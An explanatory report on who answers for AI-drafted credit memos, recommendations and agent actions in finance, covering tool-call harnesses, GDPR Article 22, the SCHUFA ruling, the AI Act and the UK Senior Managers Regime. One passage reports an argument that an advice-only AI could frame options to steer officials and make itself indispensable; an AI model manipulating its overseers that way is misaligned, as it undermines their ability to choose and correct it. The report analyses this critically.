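# Human responsibility for decisions made with generative AI: advice, sign-off and automated execution in finance

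## What separates a draft, a recommendation, a decision and an executed action?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code from patterns learned in training. For written work, this mostly means large language models, which take in text and generate more, a fragment of a word at a time. People use them to summarise files, draft analyses and suggest what to do next. Some firms have also connected them to other software, so that a model's output can trigger an email, an order or a payment. A model that can use such tools to work towards a goal over several steps is called an AI agent.

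Banks have long had to say who approved or refused a loan, and why. Han notes in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) that they used to do this by pointing to the human underwriter or rerunning a fixed model. Both methods work less well when a language model writes the analysis, and the problem grows if the model's output also triggers the payment. Much depends on whether the bank lets that output serve as a draft, a recommendation, a decision or an executed action.

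A draft is text that someone may use, change or throw away. A recommendation proposes one course of action to a person who may reject it. A decision is the choice that commits a person or an institution. Execution carries out that choice, for instance by paying out a loan or sending a refusal.

A self-employed baker might ask an EU bank for €40,000 to replace an oven and refit the shop. The application includes three years of tax returns and a year of account statements. A language model drafts the credit memo, a short document on the applicant's income, debts and risks that a loan officer reads before deciding. This process is ordinary, though the figures are illustrative.

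### From text to action

On its own, the memo does nothing. It sits in a folder until an officer acts on it or a program picks it up. The usual way of letting a program pick it up is a tool call, which works like this:

1. A programmer writes a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and the details it needs. The bank's software sends this list to the model together with the baker's file.
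2. The model generates text as usual, but in place of prose it can generate a string in a fixed format, such as `{"tool": "send_decision", "application": "48213", "outcome": "decline"}`. Nothing has happened to the baker yet.
3. Ordinary software around the model, which programmers often call the harness, parses the string. It checks that the tool exists and that the details have the right form. If the application number is missing, the call fails and the model receives an error message.
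4. The harness checks permissions. May this agent use this tool, for this customer, up to this amount? Does a person have to approve first? This check exists only if somebody built it.
5. The harness executes the call, using the bank's own credentials to reach the letter system or the payment system. Now the bank has refused the baker.
6. The result goes back to the model as more text ("letter sent, 14:02"), and the model generates the next step, which may be another tool call.

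A language model outputs only text, but whether that text moves money depends on how the surrounding system parses it, checks permissions and executes the action. People designed those steps and can change them. If someone deletes the line of code that runs the tool, the same text becomes an entry in a log file. As a description of the whole system, "it only produces text" therefore depends on how the model is connected, and it can stop being true overnight without any change to the model.

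Tools also differ widely in their effects. Looking up an exchange rate changes nothing. Requesting a credit report changes little, although in some countries it leaves a trace on the borrower's file. A €40,000 payment, however, is hard to undo.

A system can execute an action even if the model makes no tool call. Suppose the memo always ends with "Outcome: approve" or "Outcome: decline", and the IT department adds a rule that copies this line into the loan system and sends the matching letter. The model's text now triggers the approval or refusal of loans, though nobody at the bank would call it an agent. Han makes a related point about orchestration, which sets which agents run, in what order and with what information. He calls it a hidden policy layer because rearranging the agents can change the financial action even when the underlying model stays the same.

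### Four stages of work and four levels of authority

Engineers argued about how to describe partial automation long before language models existed. An influential early scheme, by Sheridan and Verplank, used a single scale of ten levels, on which more automation always meant less human control. Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

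*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A designer can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The paper also argues that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work off them.

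For the baker's loan, acquiring information means collecting the statements, the tax returns and a credit report. Analysing it includes working out that €40,000 over five years at 7% interest costs about €790 a month, and comparing that with an average monthly profit of, say, €2,900. Selecting a decision means choosing to approve, decline or offer less. Implementing it means sending the letter and paying out the money.

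Han cuts the matter differently, by how much authority the institution hands over. His four levels are assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously, and he sets out what each one looks like in five areas of finance. In trading, for example, an agent may retrieve market data, propose trades, submit orders that someone has approved, or execute and adapt by itself. The two schemes fit together, though not one to one:

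| Authority level | Acquire | Analyse | Select | Implement | Credit example from Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Model | Model in part, officer in part | Officer | Officer | Retrieve credit data |
| Recommend | Model | Model | Model proposes, officer chooses | Officer | Recommend terms |
| Act with approval | Model | Model | Model proposes, officer approves | Software, after approval | Issue approved terms |
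| Act autonomously | Model | Model | Model | Software | Approve, deny or price |

In the table, the officer has the last word under both "recommend" and "act with approval", but has to carry out the decision only under "recommend". Under "act with approval", the system carries it out once the officer approves.

A model's authority level is a poor measure of its influence because it records only what the model is formally permitted to do. A model authorized only to assist can still determine the result if the officer believes everything in its summary. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can occur at any level where a person reads that output.

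### The baker's loan at each level

Suppose the bank uses the same model throughout and changes only the connections.

At the assist level, the model collects the documents and summarises them. The officer reads the summary, ideally with the statements open, works out whether the baker can afford €790 a month, decides, and enters the decision in the loan system. The model can still lead the officer to make a mistake. For example, if the summary leaves out an overdraft, the affordability calculation is based on incomplete information.

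If the AI is also allowed to recommend, it ends the memo with a recommendation, such as lending the baker €25,000 instead of the €40,000 requested. The officer now starts with a proposed answer and has to test it, accept or reject it, and enter the outcome. No loan is made until the officer does this. Courts have tests for whether an officer who accepts every recommendation is still the one deciding.

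When the model has authority to act on approval, it generates both the memo and the tool call that would issue the offer. The harness holds the call until the officer approves it. The officer sees the memo, the terms and two buttons, and one click sends the offer to the baker. Approving takes a second, whereas before the officer at least had to type in the figures.

The officer's role depends on what happens if nobody clicks. If the call waits, the officer approves each offer before it takes effect and is a human in the loop. If the system goes ahead after 24 hours of silence, it is in substance acting autonomously, and the officer is a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can object, whatever the bank's policy document calls the role.

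At the fully autonomous level, the harness runs the call immediately, and the baker might have an answer within a minute. The officer does not handle the application, and instead watches totals, reviews a sample of finished cases and takes up complaints.

Small changes in the model's output matter much more in this last arrangement. In Han's experiment on credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, a routine model refresh shifted one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross a policy threshold. An officer reading that score as one item in a file might well have made the same decision before and after the refresh, whereas an autonomous system applying the threshold gives the applicant a different answer.

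The bank used the same model in all four arrangements and changed the list of tools, the permission check and the officer's screen. According to Han, the burden of evidence changes with them. When an agent only summarises a file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision, but a bank whose agent may refuse the loan needs enough of a record to explain the refusal, and to let an auditor review it, months later.

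### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use these words interchangeably, and in the baker's case they can point to three different parties.

Whoever has the job of doing a task is responsible for it. The loan officer is responsible for checking the memo, and the IT team is responsible for building the permission check. Managers can divide tasks, pass them on, and hand some to software.

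Accountability means having to explain the outcome and bear its consequences, whoever or whatever did the work. If the bank wrongly refuses the baker, the accountable person might be the head of small-business lending, who never saw the file. That person remains accountable when a model does the drafting, because the model can generate an explanation but cannot bear the consequences.

Legal liability is narrower. It exists where a law or contract allows a court or an authority to order someone to pay compensation or a penalty, and it often falls on the institution rather than on any individual in it. An executive may be accountable for a blunder that broke no law. A bank may be liable to a customer for an employee's mistake even if nobody outside the bank learns who made it.

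Several parties can be liable at once, for instance the bank and the company that supplied the model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, based on a worldwide survey, distinguishes shared liability, where each party is liable only for its own part of the harm, from joint liability, where the injured person can recover the whole sum from any of them.

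Suppose a court sets the baker's loss at €10,000 and assigns 70% to the bank and 30% to the vendor. With shared liability, the baker collects €7,000 from the bank and €3,000 from the vendor. With joint liability, the baker can collect all €10,000 from the bank, which then has to recover €3,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt and can't pay, the baker loses that €3,000 under shared liability, and the bank loses it under joint liability. The survey also offered a "case-by-case" option, where the split depends on the circumstances and usually on the contract.

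The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance slightly blurs accountability and liability. Its question about who should have "primary accountability" for AI-related harm lists "direct vendor liability" and "joint liability" among the possible answers. These are separate issues, since a respondent could reasonably want the bank to be accountable to its supervisor and the vendor to pay for the damage.

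### How far finance has moved from drafting to acting

The trade publication TechInformed (2026) reported in June that 52% of surveyed financial firms were "already actively adopting" agentic AI. This figure comes from the Cambridge survey and is easy to overinterpret.

The 52% figure comes from a sample of 352 financial firms, made up of 203 fintechs (younger, digital-first companies) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. They completed a web questionnaire between October 2025 and January 2026. The figure combines the 29% that were piloting agentic AI with the 23% that were scaling it up or transforming their business with it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own summary, describes firms as "already experimenting with" agentic AI, which fits the data better than "in use" would.

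The survey was voluntary, and nobody independently verified the answers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true share across the industry at that time was probably lower. Small start-ups do not seem to account for the high figure, though, since 57% of firms with 50 or more staff reported agentic adoption, against 47% of smaller firms. The share was 45% among traditional institutions, the group the baker's bank would belong to.

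Other questions produced lower figures. Asked which kinds of AI had been "achieved today", 30% of industry respondents picked agentic AI. The report also cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which has an obvious interest in the subject, in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. That is close to the Cambridge figure of 23% for firms past the pilot stage. A fairer estimate seems to be that between a fifth and a third of firms had working agents at the turn of the year, at least among those that answer surveys about AI.

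The definition is a bigger problem than the sample. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance defines agentic AI as systems that "pursue objectives through autonomous, multi-step sequences of actions". Such a system receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, calls tools such as databases, looks at the results and revises its approach. It doesn't need authority to commit the bank. The definition therefore includes an agent that only assists by searching five databases and drafting the baker's memo, but excludes the simple rule that refuses people loans by copying "Outcome: decline" into the loan system. We also can't tell from the 52% what the agents are for, because a firm testing a single coding agent counts the same as a firm whose agents approve credit.

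Firms' reports about their use of AI in general suggest that much of it is internal. The most common uses are process automation (79% at pilot stage or beyond), data visualisation (75%) and software engineering (75%). Credit risk and underwriting is at 54%, but that figure covers every type of AI, including the statistical scoring models that lenders used for years before generative AI.

The sellers are further along. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also asked 143 AI vendors for the most advanced level of autonomy their products allow:

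| Most advanced level the product allows | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| AI recommends, a person decides | 21% |
| AI acts after a person approves | 29% |
| AI acts, a person can intervene | 26% |
| AI acts with no person involved | 24% |

Half of the vendors sell a product that can act without prior approval, as do 60% of those specialising in finance. The share whose products are used that way may be lower, because a bank can buy such a product and switch on only the drafting.

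Banks appear to be cautious about letting AI make lending decisions. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial authorities, says banks are adopting AI quickly in operations and risk management but more cautiously for core financial decisions in the front office, partly because the models are hard to explain. In workshops run by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, supervisors and financial institutions similarly reported a notably low appetite for generative or agentic AI in high-stakes uses. This evidence suggests that the baker's loan application is more likely to involve a model that drafts the memo than one that refuses the loan.

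## When does advice amount to a decision?

The memo on the baker ends with "Recommendation: decline". The loan officer reads it for forty seconds and clicks "decline". The bank's records will list the officer as the person who made the decision. Whether that is accurate affects what the bank must tell the baker and whether the baker can insist that a person look at the file again.

### The person who can say no

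The ordinary view is that whoever can refuse a recommendation makes the decision. A loan officer who receives an AI recommendation to reject a baker's application could phone the baker, learn that roadworks closed the street for four months of the bakery's worst year, and approve the loan anyway. The same view applies to human advice, so a client who settles a lawsuit because her lawyer told her to has still made the decision to settle.

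Distinguishing between influencing a decision and making it also helps the baker know whom to complain to about the loan. The baker's accountant prepared the tax returns, a credit agency supplied a report, and head office wrote the lending policy. If influence were enough to make someone the decider, all of them would have decided the loan. Usually only one person could have said no, and the baker can complain to that person.

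*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), relies on much the same distinction. At the middle stage of its five-stage scale, the AI compares options and recommends, while the human decides. Mills thinks the UK's rules on the personal accountability of senior managers still work well at that stage, but he expects them to come under strain once the AI prepares actions for a person to authorise.

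A survey of 5,026 UK adults suggests that consumers care about keeping a veto. Some 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that makes recommendations about their finances, 30% would use one that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% would use one that acts by itself within preset goals. The larger drop comes when people lose the chance to refuse, although the survey asked about imagined products.

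### Advice that nobody can check

The argument against distinguishing advice from decisions is that a person can have the power to refuse advice but no sensible way to use that power. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) make this argument about central banks and financial supervisors in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. They imagine an authority whose leaders limit AI to basic advice to keep humans in the loop, and write that this "might be wishful thinking".

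The two economists reason that an AI engine works from its own internal representation of the financial system, which its operators may be unable to follow. The officials ask it to look for weak points or to compare ways of handling a failing bank. If it presents one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, they may have no real choice but to take the sensible one. An engine that optimises for a good outcome might even frame the options this way to stop its operators from choosing badly, as the economists say human advisers also tend to do.

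On this account, the problem gets worse over time. Staff check the advice carefully at first, but come to accept it after it proves right repeatedly on routine work. Managers notice that the system costs less than people and give it harder tasks. Eventually the authority cannot do its job without the system, and switching it off seems more dangerous than following its advice. The "advice only" policy is still in force by then, but it bears little relation to how decisions are made.

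This argument is conceptual, untested by experiment, and mainly concerns systemic banking crises, which are rare. A typical OECD country suffers one in one year out of 43, according to the crisis database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. An official in such a crisis therefore has almost no experience to test the machine's advice against. A loan officer has far more, having seen hundreds of files a year and later learned how many of the borrowers repaid.

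The argument still applies to parts of the baker's memo. If the memo states that repayments of €790 would take 27% of a monthly profit of €2,900, the officer can check the figures against the tax returns and can give a reason for rejecting the advice. But if it states that the account activity "resembles that of borrowers who later defaulted", the officer can't check this and must either defer to the memo or overrule it on a hunch. The range of options also matters. If the memo sets out only "approve €40,000" and "decline", an officer in a hurry may never think of lending €25,000.

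So Danielsson and Uthemann seem right only about advice to people who can't form a view without the machine, for whom a veto is of little use. A veto is much more useful to someone who has the bank statements open and time to read them. How often such people actually read the statements is a question for experiments on overreliance.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, is the EU Court of Justice's leading ruling on when an automated assessment counts as a decision. The case involved a much simpler form of this problem, in which the assessment was a single number rather than a memo.

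SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It uses a person's characteristics to calculate a score, which is the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the components and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

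That defence is the ordinary view described above, and the company making it has a commercial reason to hold that view. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The judges split this into three conditions, all of which have to hold:

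1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly. The regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the term can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. This was common ground, since SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal matters such as someone's economic situation or reliability.
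3. It must affect the person significantly. Here the judges relied on what the Wiesbaden court had found: lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and a score that is too low leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether credit is granted, even if a different company turns the applicant down.

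The judges also considered what would happen if they treated the score as mere preparation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, because it generally doesn't have that information. OQ would then get no explanation from either company.

According to a 2023 comment on Verfassungsblog, an academic law blog, it was far from clear beforehand that a score could count as a decision, and the judges settled this by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. The ruling therefore depends heavily on lenders' behaviour. A score that a bank weighs as one item among ten might not be a decision, even if the same company calculates it in the same way. The judges set no percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score.

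### The memo under Article 22

The baker is self-employed, so the loan file contains personal data and the GDPR applies. A limited company would have a much weaker claim, because the GDPR protects people. A refused loan is clearly a significant effect, so only the first two conditions remain to be checked.

If an outside vendor generates the memo and sends it to the bank, the case looks a lot like SCHUFA's, because the vendor's software evaluates the baker's economic situation and the bank acts on the result. If the bank refuses nearly every applicant with a "decline" memo, a court could well find that the vendor's recommendation was the decision.

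If the bank runs the model itself, the explanation can't get lost between two companies, so one of the judges' reasons no longer applies. The baker would have to argue that the officer's click added nothing and that the bank's own refusal was therefore automated. The CJEU didn't have to rule on that argument because it had already found that the score was itself a decision. The baker's case under the wording of Article 22 gets stronger as the officer does less. On almost any reading, the article doesn't cover a decision made by an officer who uses a factual summary with the statements open.

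The memo can still be legal if it falls under Article 22. The article prohibits automated decisions whether or not the customer invokes it, but it allows them if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the baker obtain human intervention, give a point of view and contest the outcome. The bank must also give the baker "meaningful information about the logic involved".

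The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The new text would replace the "right not to be subject" with a list of the situations in which automated decisions are lawful. Some lawyers argue that automation can't be "necessary" for a contract if a loan officer could have done the same work, but the new wording would allow the contract exception even then. Banks would find it easier to automate the baker's refusal openly. The word "solely" would stay, so it would still be unclear how much an officer has to do before a decision stops being automated. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

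### How much human involvement is enough?

British and Californian rule-makers have addressed that question more directly. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

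The Act is also more permissive than the EU rule in that a British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make significant decisions automatically, unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must still tell customers about such decisions and let them make their case, get a person to intervene and contest the result. The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful human involvement but sets no minimum itself. A review that consists of forty seconds and a click might well not qualify.

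The rules that California's privacy regulator completed in 2025 cover automated decision-making technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant matters such as lending. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody at the business meets all three conditions, the business must notify people beforehand, give them access to information about how it used the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

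Our loan officer knows how to read the memo and has the authority to overrule it, but never opened the bank statements. The officer would probably fail the Californian test, which at least makes clear what the officer should have done. But the rules are narrower than they look. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the SCHUFA case, but the regulator dropped that wording. Much consumer banking data also falls outside California's privacy law because a federal statute already covers it.

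### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use, and its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, they will impose requirements that include documentation and human oversight.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It has to fit one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or only prepares for an assessment. The Act's preamble mentions indexing, searching and translating documents as preparatory work.

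A bank might well call the baker's memo preparatory, since an officer reads it before anything happens. But the exemption doesn't apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation.

Software that sorts the baker's tax returns by year, or translates a letter from a supplier, would probably qualify for the exemption. A model that uses the same papers to work out whether the baker can afford €790 a month is evaluating the baker's economic situation, so it would probably be high-risk even if the memo contained no recommendation and the officer checked every line.

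The AI Act is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in one way. An officer's diligence can keep a bank outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but it doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, which depends on the system's purpose and what it does with the data. A bank could therefore have a high-risk system that makes no decisions in the GDPR's sense.

### When the text itself is the regulated act

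Data protection law and the AI Act both deal with how software contributes to a judgement about someone. The law on financial advice applies earlier, when a recommendation is made. In the UK, a firm that recommends a particular investment to a particular person, based on that person's circumstances, generally needs authorisation from the FCA. This is true even though the client is free to ignore the recommendation, because giving it is the regulated activity. EU law has a similar rule for investment advice.

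Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by a Gibraltar law firm, describes the British system as a ladder from education to advice. Suppose the baker lived in Leeds and had £10,000 to spare. Explaining how a tax-free savings account works is education. Setting out the choices between saving, investing and repaying debt is guidance. Since April 2026 authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", suggesting a ready-made option to a group of people in similar circumstances. Telling the baker to put the £10,000 into a named fund is advice, which brings duties to check that the fund is suitable, keep records and provide a route to compensation.

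A chatbot can move from general information to a personal recommendation in one conversation, often because the user asks what it would do in their position. Whether its developer then needs authorisation is less clear. British law regulates specified activities that a business carries on "by way of business", and the developer of a general-purpose model did not set out to advise anyone on funds. According to Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the FCA's published position is that people who use such tools are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett thinks that conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". He writes for financial advisers, who compete with the chatbots, but his complaint has some force, because an authorised firm that gave the same answer could well be giving advice, with the costs that follow.

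Mills found that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Only about two in five could correctly identify the protection they have when they use these tools for advice. Among people who had carried out a financial task, 16% used AI for financial services, mostly for information or suggestions. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites a far higher figure from Lloyds Banking Group, with 56% of adults using AI for financial questions over a year. Asking a chatbot what an interest rate means would presumably count towards the Lloyds figure but might not count towards the 16%.

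People seem to use AI most where a mistake would cost them most. In Mills's survey, 45% of those who sought debt advice used AI to help, compared with 34% of those investing and 8% of those buying vehicle insurance. The debt figure is uncertain because only 2% of the sample, about 100 people, had sought debt advice. Debt advice organisations also told Mills about clients who arrived with wrong information from a chatbot and were hard to persuade to return to a safer option.

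Some of the errors are simple. PYMNTS cites a Guardian report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, the British tax-free account, when the annual limit is £20,000. Those users could refuse the advice, but someone who needs to ask about the limit is unlikely to spot that the answer is wrong. This is the problem Danielsson and Uthemann describe, on a household scale, although here a quick search would have given the correct limit.

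Mills recommends that the FCA consider a review, within three to six months of his July report, of how people use chatbots and what harm results. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the legal boundary, or change nothing. He does not propose bringing chatbots under FCA authorisation straight away. Hassans argues that authorising every general-purpose model would be unworkable and would probably lead to tools that refuse all questions about money. That would hurt people who can't afford an adviser, and only 9% of UK consumers use a traditional one.

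The FCA has so far preferred to explain the boundary of regulated advice. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reported that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in October that the aim was to clarify the existing boundary, not just to widen what the FCA regulates. The same month, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the boundary may eventually have to move and called this a question for society and Parliament, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

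The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* summarises guidance that calling a company a technology provider does not exempt it from authorisation, and that AI providers should attach clear disclaimers backed by operational safeguards. Disclaimers could help with the two-in-five problem, but they would do little for the saver with £25,000, who would know that nobody will pay compensation and still have the wrong limit.

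### Measuring how far a recommendation moves decisions

Several of these tests depend on how much a recommendation influences the person who reads it. A bank can estimate this influence, but not from the statistic it is most likely to have on hand.

Suppose officers who see the model's recommendation agree with it in 97 of 100 files. They could be approving whatever is on the screen. It could equally be that the model is good, the files are easy, and the officers would have reached the same answers alone. Both explanations fit the 97% agreement rate and the 3% override rate, which is the share of recommendations that officers reject or change.

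To tell the two apart, the bank needs to know what officers would have done without the recommendation. It can give the same 100 files to other officers, chosen at random, with the recommendation hidden. Different people have to do this, because nobody can forget a recommendation they have already read. Suppose these officers, working blind, reach the model's answer in 80 files. The estimate is then a subtraction:

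decisions moved ≈ agreement when seen − agreement when blind = 97 − 80 = 17

The recommendation appears to change about 17 decisions in every 100, because officers who saw it agreed with it in 97 files, while officers who decided without seeing it agreed in 80. The estimate would be zero if the second group had also agreed in 97 files, and 47 if they had agreed in 50. A bank would report 97% agreement in all three cases, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the recommendation influences decisions.

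The 17 is a net figure. If the recommendation moved 19 decisions towards it and two away from it, the result would still be 17. The figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 26 if the bank used two separate random batches of 100 files. Nor does it show whether the changes were improvements, since the model may have been right each time.

The test's result also depends on what the bank hides from the blind officers. If they still read the model's summary of the baker's finances, the test measures only the effect of the last line of the memo. A summary that omits an overdraft misleads both groups equally, so its effect disappears when the bank subtracts one group's results from the other's. To measure the influence of the whole memo, the bank has to give the blind group the original statements and tax returns instead of the summary.

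An average can also hide where the influence falls. Suppose the model recommended refusal in 30 of the 100 files and approval in 70:

| | Officers see the recommendation | Officers work blind |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the 30 files marked "decline" | 29 | 16 |
| Approved, of the 70 files marked "approve" | 68 | 64 |
| Agreement with the model, of all 100 files | 97 | 80 |

Thirteen of the 17 decisions that changed are refusals. An applicant whose memo contains the word "decline" has a 97% chance of refusal if the officer sees that word and 53% if not.

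The Wiesbaden court's finding that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost all cases was of the first kind. That finding alone doesn't establish whether the score drives banks' decisions or only predicts them well, but the judges in Luxembourg also had the Wiesbaden court's statement that banks draw strongly on the score. A bank with figures like those in the table would have measured its own reliance, and would find it hard to argue that its memos are only preparation for the officer's decision.

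## Who answers for AI-drafted analysis that turns out wrong?

Suppose the memo recommends "decline" because of a mistake. The baker finished paying off a €900-a-month van loan in March, and the last payment is on page 31 of the account statements, but the model lists the loan as still running. The memo therefore subtracts €900 from the monthly profit of €2,900, and the €790 repayments on the new loan would take almost 40% of the remaining €2,000. The bank's limit is 35%. On the correct figures the repayments would take 27%, and the bank would have lent the money. The officer signs the refusal, the old oven fails in November, and the bakery misses the Christmas trade.

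### Who could have caught the van loan

| | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | That the van payments stopped in March | This one decision |
| Team manager | How long a proper check takes | The number of files per officer |
| Head of small-business lending | How often memos get debts wrong | Whether and how the bank uses the tool |
| Board | How far the bank relies on drafted memos | Staffing, budget and limits on risk |
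| Vendor | How the model treats closed loans | The model, and what the bank hears about it |

The officer is the obvious person to blame, having had the statements, but may not have had time to check them. Suppose the officer gets 40 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. That leaves about 11 minutes for each, including phone calls, and checking the debts against the statements takes 20. An officer who did nothing else all day could check 22 files. The officer should have told someone and was at fault for signing without doing so, but no one in that job could have checked the other 18 files.

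The manager who set the quota could do the same calculation. Managers may also be under pressure from executives, who often justify an AI system by the reduction in staff it will allow. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* reports that HSBC was looking into cutting around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would help it shrink its middle and back offices. In the same article, Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, wants people to check AI credit assessments at several points. A bank will struggle to carry out those checks if it cuts the staff who do them.

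The head of small-business lending never saw the baker's file but could have learned how often the tool got debts wrong, which would have been more useful. If the bank had run the tool on 500 old files before launch and found wrong debts in ten, the head of lending could have expected about 100 faulty memos in every 5,000. The bank could not have predicted that the baker's memo would be one of them, but it could have required a check of every listed debt or told the vendor to fix the problem first.

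International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026) says board members are often responsible for the outcomes of systems they may not understand. But a director doesn't need to understand a language model to ask how many AI-drafted memos were wrong last quarter, or who counted them.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

Banking law deals with blame that spreads across an organisation by recording in advance who is responsible. Since January 2026, EU rules have called for banks to draw up a statement of each senior manager's duties. The UK has done this for longer, so the example of the baker now moves to Leeds.

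According to the Bank of England, Britain created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis and the scandals that followed, and has applied it to almost all regulated financial firms since 2019. A parliamentary commission had complained in 2013 that bank executives hid behind an "accountability firewall". Decisions went through committees, and regulators could rarely show that any one person had made them.

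Under the regime, regulators must approve the most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm must certify people in certain other jobs that could harm customers or the firm, and reassess them at least once a year, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence, apply to nearly everyone except ancillary staff such as caterers and cleaners. These rules cover the loan officer. The head of small-business lending might hold a senior manager role in a large bank, but in a smaller one the executive above them would probably hold it.

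Senior managers also have a legal "duty of responsibility". To penalise one under it, a regulator has to show that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the duty came into force.

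The first condition is easy to overlook. A bank may refuse a loan for a bad reason without breaking any rule, and UK consumer credit rules generally don't cover business loans above £25,000, which would include this one. A regulator would more likely ask whether the bank had adequate systems and controls. A few hundred phantom van loans from an untested tool might be strong evidence that it didn't, but a single one would not.

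### What reasonable steps might mean

The law does not list reasonable steps, but under its enforcement guidance the FCA considers factors such as what the manager knew or ought to have known and whether any delegation was sensible. Probably the most useful precedent involves an ordinary computer system.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform, which a sister company called Sabis had built and would run. The platform failed, locking many customers out of their accounts, and TSB took until December to return to normal. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a letter from Sabis confirming that it was ready, although parts of the letter described what Sabis expected rather than what it had finished. The regulator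 found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed its dependence on Sabis.

By analogy, a head of lending who accepts a vendor's brochure as proof that the memos are accurate would be in a weak position. Reasonable steps would probably include testing the tool on the bank's own files, asking what the errors were, giving officers enough time for whatever check the bank relies on, and finding out when the vendor changes the model. Someone who had done this could have a good defence even though the baker got a wrong answer, because the duty is to take reasonable steps, and those will not catch every bad memo.

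Delegation rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to delegate only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee that person effectively. A language model isn't a person, so a manager presumably can't satisfy this requirement by delegating to one. An employee has to be responsible for the memo tool, and the manager has to supervise that employee.

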